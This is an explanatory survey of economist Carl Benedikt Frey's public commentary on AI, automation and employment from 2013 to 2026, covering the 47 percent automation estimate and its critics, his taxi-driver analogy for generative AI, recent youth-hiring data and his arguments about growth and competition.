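# Carl Benedikt Frey's public commentary on AI and jobs, 2013 to 2026

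## The 47 percent figure and Frey's corrections of it, 2013 to 2022

Carl Benedikt Frey is a Swedish-German economist and economic historian at the University of Oxford, where he works at the Oxford Internet Institute, is a Fellow of Mansfield College and directs the Future of Work Programme at the Oxford Martin School. He has written two books on technology and society, *The Technology Trap* (2019) and *How Progress Ends* (2025), but he is best known for a working paper of September 2013. In it, he and Maike Osborne, an Oxford machine-learning researcher who then published as Michael Osborne, estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. It was Frey's first publication as a postdoctoral researcher, according to Dunn (2023), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, and he had not expected the attention it drew. In much of his public commentary over the next nine years,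 he explained what the number meant.

### How Frey and Osborne made the estimate

Most economists in 2013 held that computers replaced people in routine work, where a programmer can write down the rules. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that machine learning had removed that limit. Given enough data, software could pick up patterns that nobody knew how to state as rules, as it had begun to do in reading handwriting and driving cars. So they asked what machines still could not do. Drawing on the engineering literature and a workshop at Oxford, they named three bottlenecks, steps that technology cannot yet do well and that therefore hold up the automation of a whole job. One was perception and manipulation, such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered home. Another was creative intelligence, where the difficulty lay less in producing something new than in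 specifying what makes a new thing valuable. The last was social intelligence, the ability to negotiate, persuade and care for people. (The two returned to this list in 2024, once generative AI had arrived.)

To turn the bottlenecks into an estimate, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if existing equipment, given the relevant data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not. They then took nine measures from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database of what jobs require. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work space represented the perception and manipulation bottleneck. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represented social intelligence.

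Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, to predict the 70 labels from the nine measures. It gives each occupation a hidden score $f$ that varies smoothly with the measures, so that similar occupations get similar scores. It then converts the score into a probability, $P = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, so a score of zero means even odds. They ran the model on all 702 occupations for which they had data, including the 70 they had already labelled. To check it, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the model averaged 0.894. That is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, which could be wrong.

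Finally, they classified all jobs in occupations scoring above 0.7 as high risk. This group made up 47 percent of roughly 138 million jobs, with 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. The cutoff is blunt, since the 47 percent includes every bartender (0.77) but no delivery drivers (0.69).

The researchers had labelled waiters 0, but the model gave the job 0.94 because, on the nine measures, waiters looked like people in jobs labelled 1. The 0.94 is the model's estimate of the probability that technology could do the entire job. It does not mean that 94 percent of waiters will be out of work, or that a machine can do 94 percent of what a waiter does. Frey and Osborne said they had left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance. In Frey's later terms, the score measures exposure, the degree to which technology could do a job's tasks, and an exposed job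 may survive for a long time. Frey and Osborne put the timing at "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

### The number in public

Governments took up the method quickly. INET Oxford, an economics institute where Frey is a senior fellow, names Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, the Bank of England and the World Bank among the method's users, along with the BBC, which built an automation-risk tool on it. Williams (2020), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, reported that the British version estimated 35 percent of UK jobs were at risk of automation. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, list further applications of the occupation scores to Australia, Singapore, Germany, Japan, South Africa and 40 developing countries.

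People often repeated the number without its qualifications. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute summed up a seminar by the two researchers as showing that almost half of US jobs were vulnerable "in the next two decades", with no "perhaps". Others made far bolder forecasts. The investor Kai-Fu Lee expected robots to take about half of all jobs within ten years, and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa put the share at 80 or 90 percent. But in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the American Action Forum traced the wider fear of a jobless future to a run of academic papers, especially Frey and Osborne's.

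In March 2019 the comedian John Oliver devoted the main segment of his HBO programme *Last Week Tonight* to automation and included the Oxford figure. According to Culturess' recap, *John Oliver dives into the complicated world of robots taking our jobs* (2019), the Oxford claim was that automation would "do away with half of our jobs", and further research had produced varied results, some a little more optimistic. The same year *The Economist* called Frey "an accidental doom-monger".

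### The 2018 article and the task-based studies

Frey's fullest correction had come out the year before. In April 2018, Osborne and Frey wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that their study "wasn't even a prediction". They had estimated how many existing jobs were automatable "from a technological capabilities point of view", and people had wrongly read this as predicting an employment apocalypse. They compared this with 1900, when more than 40 percent of the American workforce was in farming, a share that has since fallen below 2 percent. They argued that the same estimate made on the eve of electrification and the combustion engine would probably have produced a similar figure, yet the century that followed did not end in mass unemployment.

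The comparison with the move out of farm work helps put the size of the 47 percent figure in perspective. It does less to ease the worry behind the figure, because that move took several generations and the 2013 paper gave a timescale of a decade or two.

Two studies with much lower results prompted the article. The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, whom Osborne and Frey call the Mannheim group, adapted the 2013 method to a survey in which individual workers report what they do. They found 9 percent of US jobs at high risk. A later study by the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, found 14 percent across its members. The researchers argued that work varies a lot among people with the same job title, and that most people's work includes something a machine cannot do. Prospect gave the example of retail salespeople, whom the 2013 model scored at 92 percent. Only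 4 percent of them work with neither face-to-face contact nor group work.

Osborne and Frey replied that the Mannheim model used workers' sex, education and income to predict automation, so a woman with a doctorate who drove a taxi would be rated safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven one for decades. They saw no reason why such differences should affect automation. The OECD study avoided this mistake, but Osborne and Frey doubted that tasks vary enough from one truck driver to another to bring 47 percent down to 14, and they noted that the OECD had published no breakdown by occupation to support its figure. They added that firms simplify work to suit new machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but the tractor eventually changed the work of nearly all of them in the developed world.

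The objection about sex and education is hard to answer. The objection about simplified work also weakens the retail example, because a task that people now do face to face may not need a person. Cashiers deal with customers all day, but self-checkout replaced many of them, a case Frey and Osborne had already cited in 2013.

Osborne and Frey's last argument, that their model was more reliable than the OECD's because it better predicted the 70 labels, is weaker. The labels were opinions, and some were odd. The researchers had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although, as Coelli and Borland object, the official job description includes interpreting records to give advice. Osborne and Frey themselves did not treat the labels as always correct. In the same article they favored the algorithm's result for waiters over the experts' label, and cited Eatsa, a restaurant chain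 without waiters that opened in 2016, as proof that the algorithm was right. Eatsa showed that a restaurant can run without waiters, but one chain is not enough to show that the occupation as a whole is automatable.

The 0.7 threshold also explains part of the gap between the headline figures. The OECD gave 14 percent of jobs a probability of automation above 70 percent, and another 32 percent a probability between 50 and 70 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the OECD's share would be 46 percent, close to the 47 percent it was supposed to have refuted, though for a different group of countries. The 2013 model put most occupations close to 0 or 1, while the OECD's put many near the middle, so the same threshold produced very different totals.

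### From job counts to losers and voters

Frey turned to history in *The Technology Trap* (2019). The title refers to the long period before the Industrial Revolution when rulers blocked labour-saving machines, partly because craft guilds had political influence and partly because they feared unrest. In Britain the government began to side with the manufacturers instead. In an interview with Aviva Investors that year, Frey described the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the 1810s, as middle-income craftsmen whose work went to children in factories. Cheaper cloth did not nearly make up for their lost income. Frey (2019) wrote more bluntly in a CNN opinion piece, *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*, that they "were right to fight back".

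Frey also argued that particular people can lose badly even while total employment holds up. This argument differs from the one in the 2013 paper and does not depend on the 47 percent figure. His evidence was that wages had lagged behind productivity growth, the rise in output per hour worked, in early industrial Britain and again after computers spread in the 1980s. For most of the twentieth century, by contrast, mass production needed many workers and lifted them into the middle class. He told Aviva Investors that industrial robots had since reduced the number of those jobs.

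Frey argued that geography made job losses worse because the new jobs appeared in other places. He grew up near Malmö in southern Sweden, where the shipyards closed in the early 1990s and the city did poorly until a bridge let its residents commute to better-paid work in Copenhagen. He proposed transport links, more housing in successful cities, early schooling, relocation vouchers and insurance for workers forced into lower-paid jobs. He wanted large technology companies to pay more tax but opposed a tax on robots. When Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, visited him in February 2020, the two agreed that arguing over whether AI would destroy or create jobs was unhelpful, according to the Oxford Martin School's *German Federal Minister of Finance explores job automation and innovation* (2020).

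Frey also told Aviva Investors that American areas with more robots and more competition from Chinese imports were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, and that the far-right Sweden Democrats did better among voters whose jobs were at risk. In *Political Machinery* (2018), he, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen had compared local labour markets and found stronger support for Trump in 2016 where exposure to robots was greater, after allowing for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if robot exposure had not risen in the years just before the election. The correlation is suggestive, but the three-state result needs much stronger evidence, since robots and Chinese imports hit many of the same places, and figures for whole areas cannot show whether the people who lost work were the ones who changed their vote.

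By 2022 employers were short of workers. In Lewis Silkin's February podcast *In Conversation With…Dr Carl Benedikt Frey*, Frey saw little sign of widespread unemployment ahead and said that labour shortages were a cause of automation. Italian winemakers who could not get migrant pickers were buying machines, and venture capital was going into restaurant automation. He admitted that the data were limited. More complicated AI projects had mostly stalled early in the pandemic, when companies could not easily bring in experts or connect new systems to old ones.

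Frey commented briefly on the 47 percent figure, noting that he and Osborne had said "nothing about net effects on employment". Nissan uses many robots in Japan and relies more on cheap labour in India, although the same technology is available in both countries. He thought it "absolutely just impossible" to forecast how many jobs technology would have destroyed and created by 2030, and paid little attention to such forecasts.

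### ITIF's test, and the wording of the 2013 paper

Later in 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, compared the figure with actual changes in employment. ITIF's *Oops* treated the figure as Frey and Osborne's forecast that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of US jobs within 20 years. The country had added 16 million jobs since 2013. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had a score of 0.99, had grown by 16.4 percent by the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, the safest occupation on the list, had shrunk by 8.9 percent. Across all occupations, the correlation between a high score and job losses was 0.26.

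Frey had already answered the first of these points in podcast remarks earlier that year. The 2013 paper covered only the jobs technology might remove, not those it might create, so a rise in total employment does not count against it. Growth in underwriting also does not show that software could not do the work. ITIF tested a forecast that many readers believed Frey and Osborne had made, and that forecast was doing badly about halfway through its period.

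The correlation is in the direction the 2013 scores would suggest, but it is weak, and the scores account for only about 7 percent of the variation between occupations. Coelli and Borland had run a fairer version of this test three years earlier. They accepted that the 2013 paper did not predict employment and asked only whether its scores helped to explain which occupations grew or shrank relative to others between 2013 and 2018. Once they took account of the older division of jobs into routine and non-routine, manual and cognitive, the scores explained nothing more. This result is more damaging to the paper than anything in ITIF's article, because the paper had called the existing frameworks inadequate.

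ITIF also complained that the high-risk group included jobs with little chance of automation, such as barbers. The ranking supports this complaint, since it gives barbers a score of 0.80 but hairdressers, who do much the same work, a score of 0.11.

If, as Frey argues in his defence, the claim is only that technology could do certain jobs at some unspecified time, no employment figures can ever count against it. The 2013 paper, however, claimed more than that. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but they also called the probability scale "a rough timeline" on which high-scoring occupations were likely to be automated "relatively soon". They expected computers to replace most workers in transport and logistics in a first wave, and stated in the introduction that truck driving "will soon be automated". The 2018 article's claim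 that they had said nothing about pace was therefore wrong. Journalists dropped the caveats, but the timetable came from the paper. When the Lewis Silkin host opened the 2022 podcast by describing 47 percent of US jobs as vulnerable "in the next 20 years", Frey explained the method without correcting the date.

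## Generative AI and competition for knowledge work, from 2023

The 2013 paper had rated journalists, software engineers, art directors and architects as fairly safe from automation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, generative AI, which produces text, code, images and other content on request, began to do parts of such jobs. In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, Frey and Osborne wrote *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024). They asked whether they had underestimated what machines could soon do, and reexamined the three bottlenecks to automation they had named ten years earlier.

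### The three bottlenecks, ten years on

Social intelligence had changed most. In 2012 a leading chatbot, Eugene Goostman, fooled a third of the judges in a contest by posing as a boy from Odessa with poor English. A decade later Walmart was using AI to negotiate prices with some vendors. Frey and Osborne now held that AI could potentially do any task that people can do remotely, and they expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear. They made an exception for long-standing relationships, because language models produce made-up facts, which can lose a company a good customer. They noted that Amazon gave brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI for smaller contracts.

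Frey now stresses in-person communication. In September 2024 he gave the keynote at Jobs in the Age of AI, a Georgetown University and World Bank event, and afterwards recorded an interview there for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Lessons From Jobs in the Age of AI*. He told the host that if AI writes everybody's love letters, the first date matters more. Similarly, when companies all sell with AI, a polished message no longer sets any of them apart, so buyers will judge by meeting people. The 2024 article has some evidence that meetings matter. Some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and venture capitalists who could not meet founders during the pandemic fell back on partners they already knew. This supports the claim that personal contact is useful, but it doesn't show that employers will pay more for it as AI improves. That also depends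 on how many other people move into the same work.

Frey conceded less about creativity. He argued that generative AI recombines what already exists, so it suits "sequels rather than breakthroughs" (Fortune, 2023). His reason, which dates back to 2013, is that AI does best where someone can state the goal, such as the score in a video game, and nobody can state the goal for something entirely new. Frey and Osborne asked what prompt Marcel Duchamp could have given to get *Fountain*, the porcelain urinal he presented as art. They also cited an experiment in which AI's answers to a business challenge had high potential financial value but were generally less novel than people's. In the 2024 interview, Frey added that an algorithm trained in 1900 on failed flying machines and heavy birds would have concluded that people could not fly.

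Even if Frey is right about breakthroughs, few people earn a living from them. Most paid creative work is more like a sequel than a breakthrough, and Frey and Osborne conceded that new combinations of old styles could be worth a lot of money.

Physical work had changed least. Robots still did best in places that engineers had arranged for them, such as warehouses and mines. Mistakes could also be more serious, since a driverless car can kill someone, whereas a user can delete a bad paragraph. But engineers also change the work to suit the machine, as Frey and Osborne had argued in 2018. They automated laundry by inventing the washing machine, not by building a robot to wash clothes by hand and hang them on a line. Frey told MIT Sloan Management Review that anyone who goes through a job task by task will conclude that driving needs finger dexterity, because a driver holds the wheel. Finger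 dexterity was one of the nine measures in his 2013 model, so the warning applies to that model too.

### A GPS for language

Frey and Osborne expected generative AI, in its 2023 form, mainly to make existing jobs easier. They did not consider it an automation technology, because someone still had to write the prompt, choose among the results and edit them. They used taxis as an example of how making a job easier could hurt the people already doing it.

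A taxi driver who knew every street in New York once had a valuable skill that newcomers lacked. Satellite navigation made that skill nearly worthless. Uber, which matches passengers with drivers through an app, then let people with little knowledge of a city drive for money there. These changes lowered the barriers to entry, which are the skills, costs or rules that keep new workers or firms out of a market. According to Frey and Osborne, the number of jobs did not fall, but competition increased and established drivers earned less.

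They suggested that language models might do the same for writing, design and code. Training a model takes so much text that its makers use large parts of the internet, most of it written by people of ordinary ability, so the model's output tends towards the average. It therefore helps a weak writer more than a strong one. Early experiments supported this. Software developers using GitHub's Copilot finished a task 56 percent faster, and the less experienced among them gained most. Studies of writers and customer-service agents also found the largest gains among the least skilled.

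Augmentation, in which technology makes workers more capable while they stay in their jobs, can still cut pay, though economists often treat it as a change workers should welcome. Suppose a skilled writer produces ten articles a day and a novice five, and each article sells for $10, so they earn $100 and $50. With AI, the skilled writer produces twelve and the novice ten. If the extra supply pushes the price down to $8, the novice's earnings rise to $80, but the skilled writer's fall to $96 despite the higher output.

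The result depends on how far the price falls and how much more people then want to buy. Frey and Osborne thought demand for content would not grow much, because nobody has more hours in the day to watch Netflix. That is reasonable for entertainment but less convincing for software, since companies can find uses for more code without anyone having to watch it.

Frey and Osborne also admitted that simplifying a job can be a step towards eliminating it. When electric street lamps arrived, each had its own switch, and lamplighting became so easy that children could do it on the way to school. Demand for lamplighters collapsed once power companies began to switch the lamps from substations. They did not expect generative AI to reach that stage soon, because they thought the limit of language models "may not be too far from current models". This was a poor forecast. Between 2023 and 2024, AI's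 score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent, and by 2025 AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. A tool at that level does more than bring novices up to the average. Frey himself said on the unSILOed Podcast episode *Economic Growth in the Age of Automation* that he could not think of an AI application that did anything other than automate work or help people do existing work a bit more productively.

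### What Uber did to taxi drivers

The taxi story rests on Frey's own research. Berger, Chen and Frey (2017), in *Drivers of Disruption*, used the fact that Uber reached American cities at different times. They took the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015 and compared changes in drivers' work and pay where Uber had arrived with changes where it had not. In simplified form, they estimated

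$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \theta_t + \delta\,\text{Uber}_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the logarithm of drivers' employment or earnings in city $i$ and year $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ captures lasting differences between cities, $\theta_t$ captures nationwide changes from year to year, and $X_{it}$ covers local conditions such as unemployment. $\text{Uber}_{it}$ switches from 0 to 1 in the year Uber arrives, so $\delta$ is the estimated effect of its arrival. As a further check, they compared taxi drivers with bus and truck drivers in the same city, whom Uber did not affect.

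Hourly earnings of drivers on a payroll fell by up to 10 percent relative to cities without Uber. Hourly income for self-employed drivers, including Uber's own, rose by up to 10 percent. The published version, *Drivers of disruption* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018), puts the relative fall for incumbent taxi drivers at about 10 percent. Frey bases his analogy on this figure.

The evidence on jobs is much weaker. Total taxi work rose by an estimated 8 percent or so, but the margin of error ran from a fall of around 6 percent to a rise of around 24 percent. The estimate for self-employed drivers, a rise of almost 50 percent, was also too imprecise to rule out no rise. Because the census survey samples different people each year, Berger and colleagues could not check whether the same drivers stayed in the trade.

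Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) used tax records to answer that question in *Driving the Gig Economy*. They confirmed that ride-hailing brought in many new drivers, but also found that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to leave the industry. Few of those who left took other jobs, according to NBER's summary of the work, *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*. High earners were no more likely to leave than before. Four years after Uber's entry, their annual earnings were $1,200 lower in cities with unregulated taxi markets and lower by about a third of that amount in more regulated ones.

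The evidence supports the drop in pay, but "incumbents kept their jobs" is true mainly of the better-paid drivers. The difference between cities also matters when extending the analogy to lawyers or doctors, because AI does not abolish their licensing requirements.

### From New York to Manila, and the risk to cities

Accounting, unlike a taxi ride, can be done from another country. In an interview that the World Economic Forum recorded at Davos in January 2026, Frey said that an accountant in New York earns about ten times as much as one in Manila. If AI narrows the gap in what the two can produce, he expects more of the work to move to Manila. In 2024 he had made the related point that trade in services runs mostly between countries that use English, and that machine translation opens it to others. He is therefore more hopeful about poorer countries than about rich ones, and compares their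 opportunity with the spread of car making from Detroit to places with cheaper labour.

The example does not explain why the work has stayed in New York. A tenfold pay gap is probably larger than the gap in productivity, so Manila was probably already the cheaper place to do the books. Licences, knowledge of American tax law and clients' trust are likely reasons the work has not moved, and AI does not remove all of them. The argument also holds only if AI is good enough to make the Manila accountant nearly as productive as the New York one, but not so good that the client needs neither.

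Frey (2025) argued in the *New York Times* that the same change is a threat to rich cities. His August op-ed, *The 1970s gave us industrial decline. A.I. could bring something worse*, compared San Francisco, New York and Washington with the manufacturing towns of the 1960s, which did not see their decline coming. He cited a Brookings Institution estimate that 43 percent of workers in San Jose could see AI transform at least half of their tasks. He wrote that a decline could be worse than that of the 1970s because knowledge workers earn more than assembly-line workers did, and their spending supports more restaurants, shops and transit.

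Frey wrote that decline was not inevitable, although a 2025 New Savanna blog post excerpted the piece under a blunter title, *The handwriting's on the wall, reinvent or be destroyed by AI*. Detroit had heavily subsidized its three big carmakers and declined anyway. Boston had moved from shipping to manufacturing and later to technology and finance, each time with the help of educated young people. He wanted cities to invest in transit, schools and public spaces, make it easier to change jobs, and encourage competition.

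He cited unemployment among recent graduates, which had climbed to levels typical of a downturn, as evidence that trouble had begun. In the same piece he wrote that there was little sign of AI taking jobs on a large scale, so the graduates' difficulties were at most a hint. The Brookings number measures exposure, but readers could easily mistake it for a forecast of job losses, as they had with the 47 percent figure.

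At Davos, Frey said that many knowledge workers are unprepared to lose status if AI does their work or lets less skilled people do it for lower pay. He called this a question of meaning and purpose as well as economics. In their 2024 article, he and Osborne had argued that white-collar workers may respond to such losses by using their influence, which is greater than factory workers had, to slow AI down. Their example was the joint strike by Hollywood's writers and actors in 2023.

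### Young workers in 2026

If knowledge work changes as taxi driving did, more people should be entering it and those already there should be earning less. The best data so far show little evidence of either.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records up to June 2026 from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

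Base pay had not moved much either. Among people who stayed with the same firm, it grew a little more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, which is weakly consistent with Frey's account, but older workers who started new jobs in exposed occupations did slightly better than others. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which might be the first parts of a well-paid professional's income to suffer.

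Part of the explanation may be that a graduate usually needs someone to create a post, while an Uber driver does not. If AI takes over the simple, checkable tasks that used to justify hiring a junior, the work gets easier but the job gets harder to enter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a distinction drawn by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Technology that replaces the expert part of a job, as navigation did for taxi drivers, can lower its pay, while technology that replaces the inexpert part can reduce the number of jobs and raise the pay of those who remain. The American numbers look closer to the second case, or to a mixture in which the effects on pay cancel out.

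Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists. Job losses among young workers were concentrated in occupations where AI does the task. Employment was flat or rising where it assists, with the clearest gains among workers over 40. Frey and Osborne had expected novices to benefit most from AI assistance, but the experiments they relied on measured people already doing the work, so they could not show whether a firm would hire more novices.

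Some of the new competitors Frey describes would not appear in these records, which cover full-time staff at mostly larger American firms. Freelancers are missing, and work that moved from New York to Manila would look like a fall in junior hiring in New York. But the shortfall also exists among bank tellers, receptionists and others who cannot work from home, so offshoring cannot fully explain it. AI may not fully explain it either, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it. Their estimate of the shortfall in the most exposed jobs, compared with the least exposed, halves from 18 to 9 percentage points when they allow for education, and the shortfall is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

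France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues from October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI heavily showed no clear fall in total staff. Incumbents were keeping their jobs, as in Frey's version of the taxi story, but unlike in that story, fewer newcomers were joining them.

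Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) used the French figures to link remote work with ease of automation, which is close to Frey and Osborne's rule about remote tasks. In the American data, however, controlling for whether people can do a job from home barely changes the gap.

If Frey's taxi analogy holds, services should also get cheaper. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, reported by Genre and Parpais in early 2026, firms did not expect any significant fall in their selling prices. The survey is a weak test because it covered businesses of many kinds, but it shows no sign of the price competition that Frey's argument depends on.

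Canadian evidence fits neither his account nor the simpler claim that AI is replacing junior workers. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In an earlier analysis, described in Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, the agency found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. Growth was weaker for the young, but also for people without a degree, who tend to hold less exposed jobs. A generally poor market for new workers would explain that better than AI.

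Frey's op-ed matches the American and French figures better than his taxi analogy does. In August 2025 he warned that entry-level jobs might disappear, and five months later at Davos he described AI as a technology that lowers barriers to entry. Both can be true if AI makes it easier for an accountant in Manila to compete for work but harder for a graduate in New York to get a first job. In that case, the first people to lose out in rich countries would be those trying to enter a profession, whereas in the taxi analogy they were existing drivers.

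## Growth, new industries and institutions, from 2025

Since 2025, Frey has talked less about which jobs machines can do than about whether AI will create new ones. In *How Progress Ends*, published in September 2025, he argues that progress is not automatic, and that leading countries stall when institutions that once served them well no longer suit the technology of the day. He had been trying out the argument in public for months beforehand.

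### Old things more cheaply, or new things

At the 2025 DLD technology conference in Munich, Frey compared the automatic elevator with the telescope. The elevator eliminated the operator's job and changed little else, while the telescope opened up a new part of science. According to DLD News, he credited twentieth-century growth to inventions such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, which created whole industries. Automation alone, he said, eventually "runs into diminishing returns". If operators' wages are 2 percent of the cost of running a building, automating the elevators can save at most 2 percent of that cost.

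In his Davos interview with the World Economic Forum, Frey said that if people had done nothing but automate since 1800, farms would be productive and textiles cheap, but there would be no aeroplanes, antibiotics or computers.

Frey thinks computers have done more to improve old activities than to create new ones. On Info-Tech Research Group's podcast *AI Bust*, he compared them with cars. Carmaking needed suppliers of parts and of the machine tools to make them, and cars then led to road haulage and mass tourism. Computers also created industries, but smaller ones, mostly in a few places such as the San Francisco Bay Area. He saw AI as continuing this pattern, and expected any productivity boost from it to be short-lived unless AI led to new kinds of products.

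Frey (2025) gave the figures behind his pessimism in *AI alone cannot solve the productivity puzzle*, a *Financial Times* op-ed published in June 2025. He wrote that productivity growth in advanced economies had slowed from about 2 percent a year in the 1990s to about 0.8 percent in the past decade, despite ever-faster computers. Research had slowed as well. He told the Munich audience that keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, took 17 times as many engineers as in 1982.

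His explanation draws on the economist Gary Becker's observation that parents with more children can invest less in each. Frey argued that scientists face the same trade-off. Computers saved them time, but they used it to take on more projects instead of going deeper into one, because universities reward frequent publication. Researchers who work on many projects are less likely to make a breakthrough. This may explain part of the slowdown, but the Moore's Law figure has a simpler explanation: transistors get harder to shrink as they get smaller, regardless of academic incentives.

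In the op-ed, Frey also repeated his view that breakthroughs come from people, not language models. That view is out of date, since AI has now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But solving such problems is different from creating new industries, and Frey's claim about growth depends on what companies go on to make.

### What happens to jobs

Frey derives the effect on jobs from the same distinction. Total hours worked are output divided by output per hour, so their growth rates are related approximately as follows:

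$$g_{\text{hours}} \approx g_{\text{output}} - g_{\text{productivity}}$$

If automation raises productivity by 3 percent a year but customers buy only 1 percent more of the same goods, hours worked fall by about 2 percent a year. At Davos, Frey described this as a growing "decoupling" of productivity from jobs. But he expected productivity growth in such an economy to be modest, because most growth comes from new activities.

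New industries change the result by giving people something else to buy. They hire workers directly, and the money those workers and the owners earn pays for more restaurant meals, yoga classes and other services people like to get in person.

Automation can also add jobs without a new industry, if lower prices bring in enough customers. Frey's own example of the car shows how hard it is to separate this effect from the jobs created by a new industry. He acknowledged on the Info-Tech podcast that the Model T would not have become the people's car if Ford had not found cheaper ways to build it. Much of the employment he credits to a new product therefore depended on better manufacturing methods.

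### Why large firms automate

Frey says that whether companies use AI for savings or for new products depends partly on their size. If an AI system cuts a dollar from the cost of each item, a company that sells ten million items a year saves $10 million, while one that sells ten thousand saves $10,000, which may not cover the cost of installing the system. A small firm therefore has little to gain from cutting costs and needs something new to sell. A large firm has a further reason to avoid new products, because they may take sales from its existing ones.

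An industry dominated by a few large firms will therefore put more of its effort into automation. Frey (2025), in *Carl Benedikt Frey on AI and Growth*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) podcast, applied this to the industries that use AI as well as to the companies that build it. He made the same case at a Resolution Foundation event in London, which ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, covered in *Is AI the cure for economic stagnation?* (2025). ICAEW repeated the old misreading of the 47 percent figure as a forecast of job losses.

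In *AI, Automation and the Future of Work* (2025), a SuperDataScience podcast episode from the month of the book's release, Frey described how a successful company changes with age. It experiments at first, then settles on a product and works on making it more cheaply. Once it has made most of the savings it can, it earns more from a dollar spent on keeping out competitors than from a dollar spent on the factory. Kodak was early to digital photography but held back for fear of hurting its existing business. Google's researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was first to launch a product like ChatGPT. Frey suggested that Google may have been protecting its advertising income.

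Google is an awkward example for Frey, since it is a very large company and it paid for the original research. Google DeepMind also produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which Frey has called arguably AI's most celebrated scientific feat. Large firms can clearly make discoveries, but Frey's claim that they may be slow to sell them is stronger.

He also cited research showing that inventors become less productive after moving from start-ups to large incumbents, although he told SuperDataScience that he did not know whether this held for Google. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, because large companies tend to hire inventors, or buy their start-ups, just after a success that would be hard to repeat.

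### Fewer new firms

Cloud computing has made it far cheaper to start a company, yet Frey says that fewer new firms are entering markets in countries from the United States to China. He infers that something must be making entry harder, and he gave Info-Tech several possible causes. American corporate lobbying has roughly doubled since the 1990s, and Frey links it to rules that protect existing firms. Some patent examiners grant weak patents to companies that later employ them. Established firms buy promising start-ups to shut them down. Patents last 20 years even for digital technology that is obsolete in 18 months, and many are so vague that only a court can settle what they cover, and going to court is expensive for a small firm.

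In medicine, the bottleneck is clinical trials. Even if AI helps a start-up find a drug, trials cost so much that the company usually needs a large pharmaceutical partner. Frey concludes that AI can speed up discovery without bringing many new competitors into the market.

The factors he lists are plausible, but a fall in business entry does not show how much each one matters. Cheap computing helps large firms as well as small ones, and an ageing workforce could also reduce the number of founders.

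Frey (2025) made his fullest historical case in the IMF's magazine, in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*. He argued that central coordination suits a country that is catching up, because planners can see what works elsewhere and copy it. At the frontier nobody knows what will work, so it helps to have many people trying different ideas. When the venture capital firm Bessemer turned down Google in 1999, Google could go to other investors. A Soviet aircraft engineer whom the Red Army turned down had only two or three other places to ask, and if they also refused, the idea was dropped.

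Japan is his main example from a market economy. By 1980 its car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of its research and development went into better processes. Its large business groups shared technology among themselves and excluded outsiders. Japan then largely missed the move into software. In the United States, antitrust action pushed IBM to sell software separately from hardware, which made room for companies such as Microsoft. The break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T meant that no single company controlled the early internet.

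The contrast fits his theory well, since a system that favoured large firms was very good at improving processes and poor at creating new kinds of business. But Japan's share and property prices also collapsed in the early 1990s, and its banks were in trouble for years afterwards, which would have slowed growth under any competition policy.

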